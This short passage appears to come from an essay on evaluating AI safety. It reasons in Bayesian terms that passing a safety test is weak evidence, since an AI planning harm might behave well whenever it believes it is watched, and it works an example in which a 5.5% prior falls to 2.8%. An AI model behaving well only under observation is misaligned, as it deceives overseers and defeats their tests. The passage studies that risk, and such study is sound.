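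Reassuring evidence may be weak, because an AI that planned to cause harm might behave well whenever it thought people were watching. If half of such AIs would pass a safety test that every harmless AI passes, a pass only halves the odds. That would lower a prior of 5.5% to 2.8%, still well above the threshold. A test that a dangerous AI could not pass by pretending would be more useful, and its value would depend on how rarely such an AI passed.
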